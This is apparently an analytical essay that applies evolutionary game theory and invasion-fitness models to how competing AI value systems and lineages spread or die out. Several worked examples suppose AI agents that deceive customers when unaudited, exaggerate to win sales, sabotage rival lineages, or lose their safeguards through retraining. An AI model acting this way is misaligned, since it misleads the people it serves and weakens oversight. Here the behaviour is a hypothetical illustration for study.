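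After the first step, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average. If a value system lost holders at that rate, the remaining holders would have to grow about 11% faster than its rivals to keep its share steady. This isn't a forecast for real AI values, because nobody in the experiment was trying to preserve the preference, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of their output passed the filter. The trait was also hard to detect. Without the standard instructions used in training, tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-trained models. Whether goals would last through many rounds of deliberate redesign is still an open question, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

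### Survival of the flattest

In the table above, A's successors grew just as fast after their goals changed. Suppose instead that the change disrupts their design, so they grow by only 5% per generation. A's lineage as a whole then has an exponent of 1.08, and B's lineage, with an exponent of 1.10, takes over. A's original design grows twice as fast as B's, but A loses because it can't reproduce that design reliably.

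A design that reproduces quickly can lose to a slower one whose offspring are harmed less by small changes. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". They picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar designs are close together. The fast design is on a tall, narrow peak, so small changes make its offspring much less fit. The slower design is on a lower, flatter hill, where most altered offspring do nearly as well as their parents.

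*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested the idea with computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly. Populations evolved in 40 pairs, and one population in each pair mutated four times as often as the other. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two types competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower type, from the high-mutation population, won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* later found a similar trend. As the networks evolved under frequent mutation, fatal mutations became rarer and mutations with little or no effect became more common.

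*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) gives a rule for when the slower type wins, which is when it has the higher effective fitness. A type's effective fitness is its replication rate multiplied by the probability of a correct copy. If a sequence has ν parts and each is copied correctly with probability *q*, the whole sequence is copied correctly with probability *q*^ν. In one example, the fast type replicates at a rate of 10 and has 20 parts, while its mutants replicate at a rate of 2 and always produce more mutants. The fast type persists only if 10 × *q*²⁰ is more than 2, which requires *q* above 92.3%.

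The same rule applies to a value system of 20 principles that must all survive a redesign. If its holders grow by 20% per generation and a perfectly transmitted rival grows by 10%, each principle must survive with a probability of at least 99.6%, or the rival gains on it. The requirement is stricter for values than for organisms in one respect, because a successor that thrives with different goals still counts as a loss.

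But reliable transmission doesn't guarantee a large share. In the earlier table, B's values did better than A's original ones but still ended up with only 1.3% of the compute, because A's altered successors kept growing by 20%. If those successors' goals kept changing, they might not share one value system.

When AI systems design their successors, simple goals may have an advantage over complicated ones because they have fewer parts that can go wrong. Goals that survive many kinds of redesign, perhaps including gathering resources, may also have an advantage because the systems that hold them can check their successors less.

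## Entering from rarity: invasion fitness, and why entry is not replacement

In Harris's model, a program's fitness stays the same whatever its rivals do. But AI systems that compete for customers and chips affect one another's growth, so a value system's prospects depend on which others are already common. To displace an established rival, a newcomer has to grow while rare and keep growing until the rival is gone. Many newcomers could grow at first but stop before that point.

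### Invasion fitness

Invasion fitness measures whether a newcomer can get started. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, define it as the long-run average growth rate of a rare type, X, in the environment, E, that the resident creates. If *n*(*t*) is the size of X after *t* cycles, then

ρ(X, E) = lim (1/*t*) ln(*n*(*t*)/*n*(0)) as *t* → ∞.

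X can spread if ρ is positive, and it dies out if ρ is negative or zero. Because ρ averages log growth, it accounts for good and bad periods.

The definition also works when the members of a lineage are at different stages. Suppose each copy in use has an 80% chance of staying in use for another cycle and launches an average of 0.3 new copies, which spend one cycle in training before they enter use. Starting from 100 copies in use, the total grows by 10% in the first cycle, 7.3% in the second and 8.0% in the third, then settles at about 7.8%. Starting from 100 copies in training, the total doesn't grow in the first cycle but settles at the same rate. According to Metz and colleagues, a theorem guarantees a single long-run rate under very general conditions, as long as the environment has no lasting trend.

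The resident's invasion fitness is zero. A type with a positive long-run growth rate would eventually exceed any limit, and one with a negative rate would disappear, so neither could be a permanent resident. The resident's numbers can still fluctuate, but its average growth approaches zero over time. If they swing between 50 and 100 forever, total log growth over 1,000 cycles is at most ln 2, or less than 0.0007 per cycle. To enter, a newcomer therefore needs a positive long-run growth rate in conditions where the resident's is zero.

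Total AI compute is still rising, so a resident AI lineage may grow for years. Measuring each lineage's share of compute instead of its absolute amount removes this trend. The entrant's invasion fitness is then its growth rate minus the resident's, which is how Metz and colleagues interpret the measure in their simplest model. For the lineages that grew by 10% and 5% per cycle in the first worked example, it is ln(1.10/1.05), or about 0.047 per cycle. This works only if the difference between the two rates stabilizes, and Gyllenberg and Geritz, in *On the notion of invasion and the definition of invasion fitness*, warn that the 1992 definition doesn't apply to every model.

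The definition assumes that the entrant is rare, because a few copies hardly change prices, chip supplies or customers' expectations. The environment then depends only on the resident, and doubling the number of copies doubles the entrant's growth. Once the entrant is common, its copies also compete with one another, and ρ no longer describes its growth.

A rare entrant can still die out through bad luck. *Fitness* (Metz 2006, in the *Encyclopedia of Ecology*) approximates the chance that one individual with a slight advantage founds a lasting line as (2 ln R0)/σ², where R0 is the average number of successors and σ² is the variance in that number. If R0 is 1.05 and σ² is 1, the chance is about 10%. With 50 copies whose luck is independent, the chance that at least one founds a lasting line is more than 99%.

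### One pair of value systems, three outcomes

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations, a standard model of two competing populations, show how the same two value systems can produce three different results. Let *A* and *B* be the amounts of compute that two lineages hold. Without a rival, A would level off at 100 units and B at 80. These limits are their carrying capacities. The equations are

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(1 − (*A* + *αB*)/100)

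d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(1 − (*B* + *αA*)/80),

where *r* is the growth rate with unlimited room, and the overlap, *α*, measures how much one unit of a rival holds a lineage back compared with one unit of its own. If *α* is 0.5, two units of B slow A's growth as much as one more unit of A does.

When A is rare and B is the resident, *A* is close to zero and *B* is 80, so A's invasion fitness is *r*(1 − 80*α*/100). When B is rare and A is the resident, B's invasion fitness is *r*(1 − 100*α*/80). The table assumes that *r* is 10% per cycle.

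| Overlap | A's invasion fitness | B's invasion fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3.75% | Both survive, A with 80 units and B with 40 |
| 1 | 2% | −2.5% | A replaces B |
| 1.5 | −2% | −8.75% | Whichever is established stays |

With an overlap of 0.5, each lineage can enter when the other is established. They settle at 80 copies of A and 40 of B, where neither grows because 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 100 for A and 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 80 for B. If an accident reduces either lineage to a few copies, it grows back, so A has the larger share but will never eliminate B.

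With an overlap of 1, only A can enter, and it takes over. With an overlap of 1.5, neither can enter, so whichever lineage is established first stays. A can't enter if B is already established, even though A would support more compute in B's place. In general, the two lineages coexist if the overlap is below 0.8, A wins if it is between 0.8 and 1.25, and the incumbent stays if it is above 1.25.

For AI lineages, overlap depends on what they share:

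- **Customers:** A medical assistant and a coding assistant would have little overlap if they served different people, but two general assistants would have a lot.
- **Compute:** Lineages that bid for the same chips have an overlap close to 1, while those that need different hardware have less.
- **Territory:** If each lineage has a licence to operate only in its own country, overlap could be almost zero.

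For overlap to exceed 1 in both directions, each unit of a rival has to harm a lineage more than one of the lineage's own units does, and sharing resources doesn't by itself explain that. It could happen if the two lineages sabotaged each other, or if each signed exclusive contracts with suppliers. It could also happen if AI agents worked best with others of their own kind, so that every new copy of B made the market less useful to A.

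Overlap can change while both value systems stay the same. If a regulator banned exclusive contracts and this reduced the overlap from 1.5 to 1, A could enter and replace B. If the regulator also reserved part of the market for each lineage and this reduced the overlap to 0.5, B would survive. Of these three sets of rules, A's values would outcompete B's only under the ban alone.

Metz describes models of this type as biologically rather unrealistic but ideal for exploring ideas and constructing counterexamples. In these two equations, the signs of the two invasion fitnesses are enough to predict the outcome after a rare entrant arrives, but they may not be enough in more complicated models.

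### Entry without replacement

A may fail to replace B even when A can enter against B and B can't enter against A. *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance* (Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues, 2002) describes three ways this can happen when a population has more than one stable state.

In the mildest case, the two types coexist even though the resident couldn't return if it were lost. Their coexistence is called "unprotected" because a shock that nearly eliminates the resident can lead to its complete loss.

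In the second case, the entrant grows and then dies out. *The Resident Strikes Back* (Mylius and Diekmann, 2001) describes this in a model of organisms that breed once and die. The residents are annuals, which breed at one year old, and the entrants are biennials, which breed at two. Young of both types compete for room in the same nursery.

Suppose a fraction *e*^(−*I*) of the young survive when their total density is *I*. Each surviving annual leaves 10 young a year later, and each surviving biennial leaves 9 young two years later. In steady conditions, a tenth of the young would survive, so annuals would just replace themselves. Each young biennial would leave only 0.9 successors, so the biennials seem certain to lose.

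But the annuals' numbers don't stay steady. Their density in the nursery alternates between about 0.93 and 3.67, so 39% of the young survive in uncrowded years and only 2.5% in crowded ones. Biennials whose young appear only in the uncrowded years leave 9 × 0.39, or about 3.5, successors each. They spread quickly:

| Year | Density of young annuals | Density of young biennials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
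| 4 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 3.55 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 3.66 | 0.004 |

By year 8, the biennials have made the even-numbered years so crowded that few annuals survive them. The odd-numbered years become uncrowded, and the annuals' cycle shifts by a year. The biennials are still tied to even years, when each now leaves only about 0.23 successors, so they die out. Mylius and Diekmann call the resident annuals "invasible, yet invincible".

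A weaker entrant would do better: if each surviving biennial left only 3 young, the biennials would still enter, but they would settle at a density of about 0.05 and never shift the annuals' cycle. After the resident has driven out the stronger biennials, new ones timed to odd years could still enter and restart the process. An observer might therefore keep seeing new types spread without any of them replacing the resident.

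An AI lineage could be caught in the same way if it trained a new model every second year, when a larger rival's low demand made chips cheap. Its growth might raise chip prices in those years and push the rival's demand into them. Unlike a salmon, though, a developer could change its schedule.

The third case is evolutionary suicide, which *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) defines as a process in which a viable population adapts in a way that leaves it unable to persist. Diekmann gives an example in which consumers live on a resource that renews itself but collapses if it becomes too scarce. Consumers that harvest faster always enter and replace slower ones, because they get more of the resource. Each replacement brings the resource closer to collapse, until one type harvests so fast that both the resource and the consumers disappear.

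Suppose AI sales agents win customers from one another by exaggerating slightly more than their rivals. Customers tolerate this up to a point, then stop using AI agents altogether. One agent that exaggerates more than the rest has little effect on customers' trust in agents generally, so it gains from entering. Its type then becomes the norm, and a type that exaggerates even more enters. Invasion fitness correctly predicts which type will win at every step, but exaggeration eventually passes the point customers tolerate, and the last type to win has no customers left.

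A population's numbers may not fall early enough to warn of extinction. Gyllenberg and Parvinen show that evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt transition to extinction as the trait changes. Gyllenberg explains that the population dies out from a relatively high density rather than gradually becoming rarer.

That condition may not hold when other species can move in. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a predator that evolves a broader diet, which lets a competing consumer enter. The newcomer abruptly changes the community, and the predator dies out. An AI lineage might similarly defeat its rivals by methods that open the market to a new one. Such evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models, but biologists have studied it little outside models, so nobody knows how common it is.

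### Why similarity makes entry more decisive

Most of these failures become impossible when the entrant closely resembles the resident. Geritz and colleagues prove this with their Tube Theorem. If a rare entrant is similar enough to the resident, and the resident is close to a stable state (a constant size or a regular cycle), the combined size of the two populations stays close to that state forever.

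The proof compares the mixed population with one of residents only. If the two types were identical, the total would change exactly as it would with residents alone. A slight difference between them adds a small error at each step. The errors don't build up, because the population returns to its stable state after small disturbances.

For example, suppose the resident's carrying capacity is 100, the entrant's is 101 and their overlap is 1. As the entrant takes over, the total rises only from 100 to 101. The theorem rules out evolutionary suicide because the total would have to fall to zero. It also rules out the resident driving the entrant back out, since that usually involves a move to a different stable state with a very different total. Replacement and coexistence remain possible because neither requires a large change in the total.

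Geritz (2004), in *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies*, goes further for residents at a constant size whose members don't differ in age or stage. For nearly all pairs of similar types, the signs of the two invasion fitnesses determine what happens:

- If only one type can enter against the other, it takes over.
- If both can enter, they settle at a single stable mixture.
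- If neither can enter, the starting numbers decide which one survives.

These results match those in the Lotka–Volterra example but hold for a much larger class of models. A further theorem shows that if a resident's traits are still under pressure to change in some direction, almost any sufficiently similar entrant that can enter will replace it. Priklopil and Lehmann, in *Invasion implies substitution in ecological communities with class-structured populations*, extend this principle to communities of several species whose members differ in age or stage.

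The theorems have exceptions. They don't give one degree of similarity that is always enough, and entrants must be more similar to the resident as it nears a point where its stable state changes abruptly. Evolutionary suicide can therefore happen even through small steps, if the last one crosses such a point. When the resident's numbers fluctuate chaotically, entrants can also fail because they may stay very rare for long periods between bursts of growth. In Mylius and Diekmann's model, the theorem doesn't apply because an organism breeds at either one year old or two, with nothing in between.

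Two AI systems are similar here if they match in whatever affects competition, which need not include their long-term goals. If strategy-stealing worked perfectly, two systems with opposite goals would count as identical competitors, and each would have an invasion fitness of zero against the other.

### When entrants are large, different or expected

The theory of invasion fitness assumes that mutations start rare and usually make small changes. AI systems can break these assumptions.

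A developer can release a new model in millions of copies on the first day. This largely removes the risk that it dies out early by chance. *Mutant Invasions and Adaptive Dynamics in Variable Environments* (Ripa and Dieckmann, 2013) emphasises that this risk is high even for advantageous mutations. The protection is weaker if one fault can disable every copy. A large launch also changes the environment immediately, so invasion fitness, which assumes the newcomer is rare, may wrongly predict whether the model will spread.

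In the Lotka–Volterra example with an overlap of 1.5, A's invasion fitness against B is −2% per cycle. But A's growth rate minus B's is *r*(0.00875*A* − 0.0025*B*), which is positive when A has more than two-sevenths of B's compute. Against an established B with 80 units, A dies out if it starts with 20 units but wins if it starts with 25. B would need more than 350 units to displace an established A with 100. An incumbent safe from small rivals may therefore lose to a rival with enough money for a large launch.

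A developer can replace one model's values with another's without the two models competing. If it moves all its customers from the old model to the new one overnight, the old model's values can disappear even if its copies could have stopped the new model from spreading through competition. Competition may still affect which developers survive to make such decisions.

New AI systems can also differ greatly from existing ones. A light update to a model may be similar enough to the existing version for entry to imply replacement, but a new architecture or a new way of earning money may not be. In that case, the entrant could coexist with the resident, fail after a promising start, or cause both to collapse. Diekmann called it a major open problem to find general conditions under which a successful entrant eliminates the resident. Without such conditions, forecasters have to model the whole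 contest, including what happens after the entrant becomes common.

Incumbents may also anticipate a rival's entry and try to block it. Suppose the overlap between A and B is 1, so A could enter and replace B. B responds to A's first few copies by signing exclusive contracts, which raise the overlap to 1.5 but reduce B's own carrying capacity. A still can't enter as long as B's capacity stays above about 67 units, so B could give up almost a sixth of its original 80 units to keep A out. A might anticipate this and wait until it could launch with more copies.

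The rarity assumption in Metz requires each individual to have a negligible effect on the environment, but even one copy of an entrant can have a large effect if the incumbent notices it and reacts. A forecaster would have to treat the incumbent's likely reaction as part of the environment when calculating the entrant's growth. The incumbent might also adopt the entrant's strategy, which would spread the entrant's methods but not necessarily its values.

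The standard theory also assumes that one contest ends before the next begins. In the example with an overlap of 1, A needs roughly 400 cycles to go from 1% of the combined compute to 99%. If a new rival arrived every ten cycles, about 40 would appear in that time. Most of them would face a mixture of A, B and earlier arrivals, and a value system that could enter against B alone might fail to enter against that mixture.

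## Resisting entry: evolutionarily stable strategies and frequency dependence

An established value system lasts only if it can keep new rivals from spreading. Some rivals do well only while they are rare, and others only once they are common.

### What evolutionary stability requires

In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, to explain why animals of the same species so rarely use their most dangerous weapons on each other. An ESS is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone in a population uses it. Maynard Smith credited the idea to Price, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

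In the basic model, individuals meet in random pairs, and the payoff from each meeting adds to their growth. Let E(X, Y) be the payoff to X when it meets Y. A resident strategy R is an ESS if two conditions hold for every alternative N:

1. E(R, R) ≥ E(N, R). Against residents, an entrant does no better than a resident does.
2. If those two payoffs are equal, E(R, N) > E(N, N). Against entrants, a resident does better than an entrant does.

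A rare entrant almost always meets residents, so the first condition usually decides whether it can spread. The second applies when entrants and residents do equally well against residents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players earn 2 each if both use strategy S₁ and 1 each in every other case. If everyone uses S₂, a player who switches alone neither gains nor loses. But when two S₁ players meet, they earn more than everyone else, so S₁ can spread and S₂ isn't an ESS.

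Selection acts on behaviour, so AI systems with different goals tie on both conditions if they act identically. Strictly speaking, a value system therefore can't be an ESS if another value system would produce the same behaviour using the same resources.

An ESS is also the best strategy only in the environment it creates. As Dieckmann and Ferrière point out, it may do badly in the environments other residents create, so scoring each strategy in advance generally won't identify it.

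### When rarity helps

Maynard Smith and Price studied a game in which two animals compete for a prize. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt. Doves retreat from hawks and share the prize with other doves. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and losing a fight subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each hawk averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3 points.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
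|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 2 |

If a fraction *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 7*h* on average and a dove earns 2 − 2*h*. With 10% hawks, hawks earn 3.3 and doves 1.8, so hawks gain share. With 70% hawks, hawks lose 0.9 per contest while doves earn 0.6, so doves gain share. The population settles at 40% hawks, where both earn 1.2.

Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a type does worse as it becomes more common. Neither disposition outcompetes the other, and if an accident changes the mixture, selection restores it. AI agents that take every commercial dispute to court might spread in the same way among agents that prefer to settle. If their advantage disappeared at 40% of the market, they could grow from 10% to 30% and still never take over.

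The 40% can describe two different populations that would bring the same number of cases to court. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) notes that a stable population may contain different types in fixed proportions, or a single type that varies its behaviour at random. If 40% of AI agents always sue and the rest never do, two value systems may be coexisting, but if every agent sues in 40% of its disputes, there may be only one.

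As long as losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, the stable fraction of hawks is the prize's value divided by that harm. Doubling the harm to 20 would halve the hawks' share to 20% and raise everyone's average payoff to 1.6. Heavier penalties for conflict would therefore make aggressive AI agents rarer without eliminating them. If the harm fell below 4, hawks would take over.

Evolutionary stability doesn't make a strategy good for the group. A population of doves would earn 2 each instead of 1.2, but the first hawk to arrive would earn 4. Maynard Smith found an even more wasteful case in contests that animals settle by waiting. The first to give up loses, and waiting lowers both animals' payoffs. In the stable population, the two contestants' combined losses from waiting equal, on average, the value of the prize.

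An arbitrary rule can prevent this waste. Maynard Smith showed that if one contestant arrives first and both know which one did, a strategy of persisting when first and retreating when second is stable, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. In the hawk–dove game, agents that follow this rule earn 2 on average against each other, while a hawk earns 0.5 against them and a dove earns 1.

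The rule can also displace the 40% mixture. A rare follower averages 1.2 against the mixture, the same as everyone else, but 2 against another follower. The mixture is stable only if agents can't tell who arrived first. AI agents that could read the times of each other's bids might adopt such a rule without changing their ultimate goals. But the opposite rule, by which the latecomer wins, is just as stable. If followers of the two rules met, they would either both fight or both hold back, and each would lose 0.5 on average.

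### Several entrants at once

The definition of an ESS considers one kind of entrant at a time. Suppose every resident in the hawk–dove game fights in 40% of its contests. If entrants that fight in 60% make up a tenth of the population, they each earn 1.10 and the residents earn 1.12. At the same share, entrants that fight in 20% would earn 1.26 and the residents 1.28. Either kind of entrant would become a smaller share of the population if it entered alone.

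If both arrive in equal numbers, however, their effects cancel, so the population as a whole still fights in 40% of contests, everyone earns 1.2, and selection removes neither entrant. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Mallikarjuna Rao and Shaiju, 2012) gives a similar example and proves that no mixed strategy can reliably resist several entrants. A mixed strategy earns the average of what its component actions earn, so it can't do better than all of them at once. The paper also proves that a strategy that resists any two kinds of rare entrant resists any larger number.

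The problem also arises when individuals inherit preferences and choose their own actions, which is closer to how AI values work. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games* (2018) gives an example in which a mixed group of entrants invades a population that was stable by the usual test. If several developers release models in the same month, a value system that could resist each new model's values alone may not resist them all at once.

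### When being common helps

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does.

Repetition can change this. Suppose pairs play ten rounds. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Defectors always defect. A reciprocator that meets a defector loses the first round and then defects in the other nine.

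| Total over ten rounds | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator earns | 30 | 9 |
| Defector earns | 14 | 10 |

If these are the only two strategies, each is an ESS. A lone defector among reciprocators earns 14 while the reciprocators earn 30, and a lone reciprocator among defectors earns 9 while the defectors earn 10. When a fraction *x* of the population reciprocates, reciprocators earn 9 + 21*x* and defectors earn 10 + 4*x*. Reciprocators therefore win only if they start with more than 1/17 of the population, or about 5.9%.

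This is positive frequency dependence, in which a type does better as it becomes more common. If growth is proportional to payoff, reciprocators that start at 10% of the population pass 50% in 13 generations and 99% in 20, while those that start at 5% die out. The two populations have the same strategies and rules, so only their history can explain why only one ends up cooperative. Diekmann compares such cases to driving on the left in Britain and on the right in most of Europe. Neither rule is better in itself, but each is unbeatable where most people already follow it.

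For AI systems, this means that a cooperative way of doing business could be secure in one market but unable to enter another. It also means that being an ESS doesn't help a strategy spread when it is rare. But longer relationships between AI agents would make it easier for reciprocators to enter, because the threshold with *n* rounds is 1/(2*n* − 3), which is a third of the population for three rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred.

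Reciprocators can also enter, however small their starting share, if they meet each other often enough. Among defectors who earn 10, a rare reciprocator needs to meet other reciprocators in more than 1/21 of its contests (about 4.8%). Copies of one AI model that mostly deal with other copies would easily exceed this threshold.

Reciprocity is a strategy, and different values can lead to it. An agent that cares about fairness might reciprocate, but so might one that wants only money and expects to meet the same partners again. If reciprocators took over, we still wouldn't know which of these value systems had won.

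In experiments too, a strategy's label can be an imperfect guide to its behaviour. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) studied populations of language-model agents with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes. The aggressive strategies defected more often on average, but some may not have. In one run that began with mostly aggressive players, only aggressive ones were left after 29 iterations. Positive frequency dependence would predict this result, but luck could also produce it in a single run with so few players.

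The threshold of 1/17 assumes a population so large that luck averages out. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, calculated the chance that a single reciprocator's descendants take over a finite population of defectors. If payoffs made no difference, that chance would be 1/*N* in a population of *N*. When payoffs affect success only slightly and the population is large, the chance exceeds 1/*N* if the threshold is below one-third. With the payoffs above, a slight effect raises the chance above 1/*N* even in a population of four.

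Selection can therefore favour replacing a strategy that meets the usual definition of an ESS. This happens most readily in populations of intermediate size. In very small populations, helping a partner also helps a major competitor, and in very large ones, reciprocators have to survive too long at a disadvantage before they become common enough to gain the advantage.

The relevant population may be small even when there are millions of AI copies. If twelve developers of equal size each set one policy for all their agents, and the agents meet at random, a single developer that switches to reciprocity controls 8.3% of the agents, which is above the threshold.

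### Entrants that make no difference at first

Reciprocators are no longer an ESS if some agents cooperate unconditionally. These agents earn 30 against reciprocators and 30 against each other, as reciprocators do. Both ESS comparisons are ties, so selection neither removes the unconditional cooperators nor helps them, and their share drifts up and down by chance.

This drift matters because unconditional cooperators never retaliate. Over ten rounds, a defector earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against a reciprocator. If a fraction *u* of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest reciprocate, a rare defector earns 14 + 36*u* while everyone else earns about 30. Defectors can enter once *u* exceeds 4/9, about 44%. If defectors then eliminate the unconditional cooperators, the reciprocators can recover only if they make up more than 1/17 of the remaining population.

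García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe indirect invasions, in which a harmless entrant makes it possible for another to enter that could not have done so by itself. When the number of rounds is uncertain and strategies can be of any kind, no strategy is an ESS, and none can resist every indirect invasion. Populations should therefore keep moving between cooperation and defection. More intelligent players wouldn't change this, since the result holds however sophisticated the strategies are. García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise.

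An AI value system might lose its safeguards in the same way. Suppose a lineage of trading agents will stop dealing with anyone who cheats. While nobody cheats, agents without this safeguard earn just as much, so retraining could gradually remove it. The loss would reduce the lineage's income only when cheats arrived. If the safeguard also takes resources, such as for keeping records of past dealings, selection actively removes it. A reciprocator that spends 0.5 on records earns 29.5 in a population where unconditional cooperators earn 30.

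Whether a strategy counts as stable also depends on which alternatives a modeller allows. If everyone knows that there will be exactly ten rounds, an agent can cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, when its partner can no longer retaliate. Against a reciprocator it earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, more than the 30 that two reciprocators each earn together. This problem disappears if the number of rounds is uncertain but averages ten, because nobody knows which round is the last. The average payoffs in the table stay the same.

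*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes a case where changing the set of available strategies reversed the conclusion. In a model of group projects that members could decline to join, people who punished free riders kept cooperation going. That model had four strategies, and only cooperators could punish. When other researchers let everyone punish everyone, which gave 24 strategies, cooperation collapsed. It survived in a version with nine strategies, where those who stayed out of the project could neither punish nor be punished.

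García and Traulsen expect this to be a problem for AI agents too, because developers of commercial agents are unlikely to reveal exactly how their agents work. Without that information, nobody can list all the ways an entrant might behave. The strength of a claim that an AI value system is evolutionarily stable therefore depends on how complete its list of possible rivals is.

### Why evolution may not arrive at a stable strategy

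An ESS resists rare entrants, but a population that starts nearby won't necessarily evolve towards it. Suppose AI lineages spend resources on attacking each other, and each does best by spending twice as much as its rivals. If the residents spend *x*, a lineage that spends *y* earns −(*y* − 2*x*)². When the residents spend nothing, any entrant that spends something earns less than they do, so zero spending is an ESS. But if everyone spends 1, residents earn −1 and an entrant that spends 1.1 earns −0.81, so spending rises step by step, away from zero.

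*Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* (Rohr and Loeuille, 2022) uses the term "Garden of Eden" for a strategy like zero spending, which no other strategy can invade but which evolution leads away from. For this reason, Diekmann considers "stable" a bit of a misnomer, and *Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) takes the first S in ESS to stand for "steady".

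The distinction could be important for AI because an update can change every copy of a model at once. An ESS protects against a few copies that behave differently, however large the difference, but not against a slight shift in the whole population. In the example, a careless update that made all agents slightly aggressive could start an arms race that no single aggressive entrant could.

Conversely, evolution can lead to a strategy that isn't an ESS. Suppose AI assistants range from very cautious to very bold, and most customers want something in between. In the earlier competition model, a lineage's carrying capacity is 100 units of compute in the middle of the range and 80 one step to either side. Capacity falls smoothly with distance from the middle, and the overlap between two lineages falls smoothly with the distance between them.

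Wherever the residents start, an entrant slightly closer to the middle has almost the same customers and a larger capacity, so it replaces them. Small steps therefore lead to the middle. What happens next depends on how strongly assistants one step apart compete:

- If their overlap is 0.9, an assistant one step from the middle can't enter, because its capacity of 80 is less than 0.9 × 100. The middle is an ESS, and evolution stops there.
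- If their overlap is 0.6, assistants on both sides can enter, because 80 is more than 0.6 × 100. The population splits into a more cautious type and a bolder one, which move apart as each escapes competition from the other.

Biologists call the split evolutionary branching. Competition would first make successive assistants more moderate and then divide them, so an observer who saw only the first stage might wrongly conclude that competition favours moderate values. After the split, the assistants would differ in behaviour but not necessarily in values. One developer with a single set of goals could sell both and give them different instructions.

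### Two meanings of frequency dependence

Biologists don't agree on when to call success "frequency-dependent". Metz and Geritz trace the term to population genetics, where the textbook models compare the fitness of different genes in generations that don't overlap. In those models, fitness is frequency-dependent if the ratio between two types' fitnesses changes with their shares of the population. Ecologists study organisms with more complicated lives and use the term more loosely.

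Metz and Geritz propose calling a model frequency-independent if all its types can be ranked in a single order, from the weakest competitor to the strongest, based only on which types can invade which. This ranking is impossible if the model contains two types that can each invade the other, or two types where neither can invade the other.

The two definitions give different results for the single-round prisoner's dilemma. When 90% of the population cooperates, defectors earn 4.6 and cooperators 2.7, a ratio of 1.7. When 10% cooperates, defectors earn 1.4 and cooperators 0.3, a ratio of 4.7. A population geneticist would call this frequency-dependent because the ratio changes. By Metz and Geritz's definition it isn't, because defectors earn more than cooperators whatever their share of the population. The hawk–dove game and the ten-round dilemma are frequency-dependent by both definitions.

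The difference matters when people argue that frequency dependence will keep AI values diverse. An AI lineage's advantage may shrink as it spreads, because better systems become harder to build or the easiest customers run out. That makes its success frequency-dependent in the geneticist's sense, but the lineage can still replace every rival. Even Metz and Geritz's stricter sense doesn't guarantee diversity, since it includes contests like the ten-round dilemma, where whichever side is common enough eliminates the other. Diversity is secure only if the holders of each value system can increase in number when they are rare.

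## When value systems can be ranked at all

Saying that one value system is more competitive than another, without specifying the environment or the competitors, ranks the two. This is a stronger claim than a forecast for one market because, even if everyone agrees on how to measure success, the ranking has to hold in every environment where the two might meet.

### Dominance

The simplest way to rank value systems is by dominance. One value system dominates another if its holders grow faster in every relevant environment. Suppose three lineages of AI sales agents differ in their values. Thrifty agents are honest and reinvest everything they earn. Lavish agents are also honest but spend part of their income on their goals now. Deceptive agents reinvest everything and lie when it pays.

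| Value system | Growth per cycle without audits | Growth per cycle with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 6% | 8% |
| Lavish | 4% | 6% |
| Deceptive | 9% | 2% |

The thrifty agents dominate the lavish ones. The deceptive agents neither dominate the other two groups nor are dominated by them, because they grow fastest without audits and slowest when there are audits.

Two systems that differ in this way are incomparable, but they aren't equally fit. Equally fit systems grow equally fast in every environment, so anything that dominates one also dominates the other. The lavish and deceptive agents aren't equally fit, because the thrifty agents dominate only the lavish ones. Two agents with opposite goals would be equally fit if strategy-stealing worked perfectly.

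Two value systems can be incomparable even when their growth in every market is known. The table already gives the growth of thrifty and deceptive agents in both markets, so no trial can show which are fitter overall. The question has an answer only once a market is specified. A trial can help when data is missing. If nobody had ever tried deceptive agents under audits, for example, a trial could show whether they belonged at the top of the ranking.

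A forecaster could take a weighted average of the two columns, which makes sense if audits come and go for reasons unrelated to the agents. Deceptive agents then do best in the long run if audits are in force less than about a third of the time, and thrifty agents do best otherwise. But if widespread deception leads to audits, how often they occur depends on which agents are winning, so the forecaster can't set the weights in advance.

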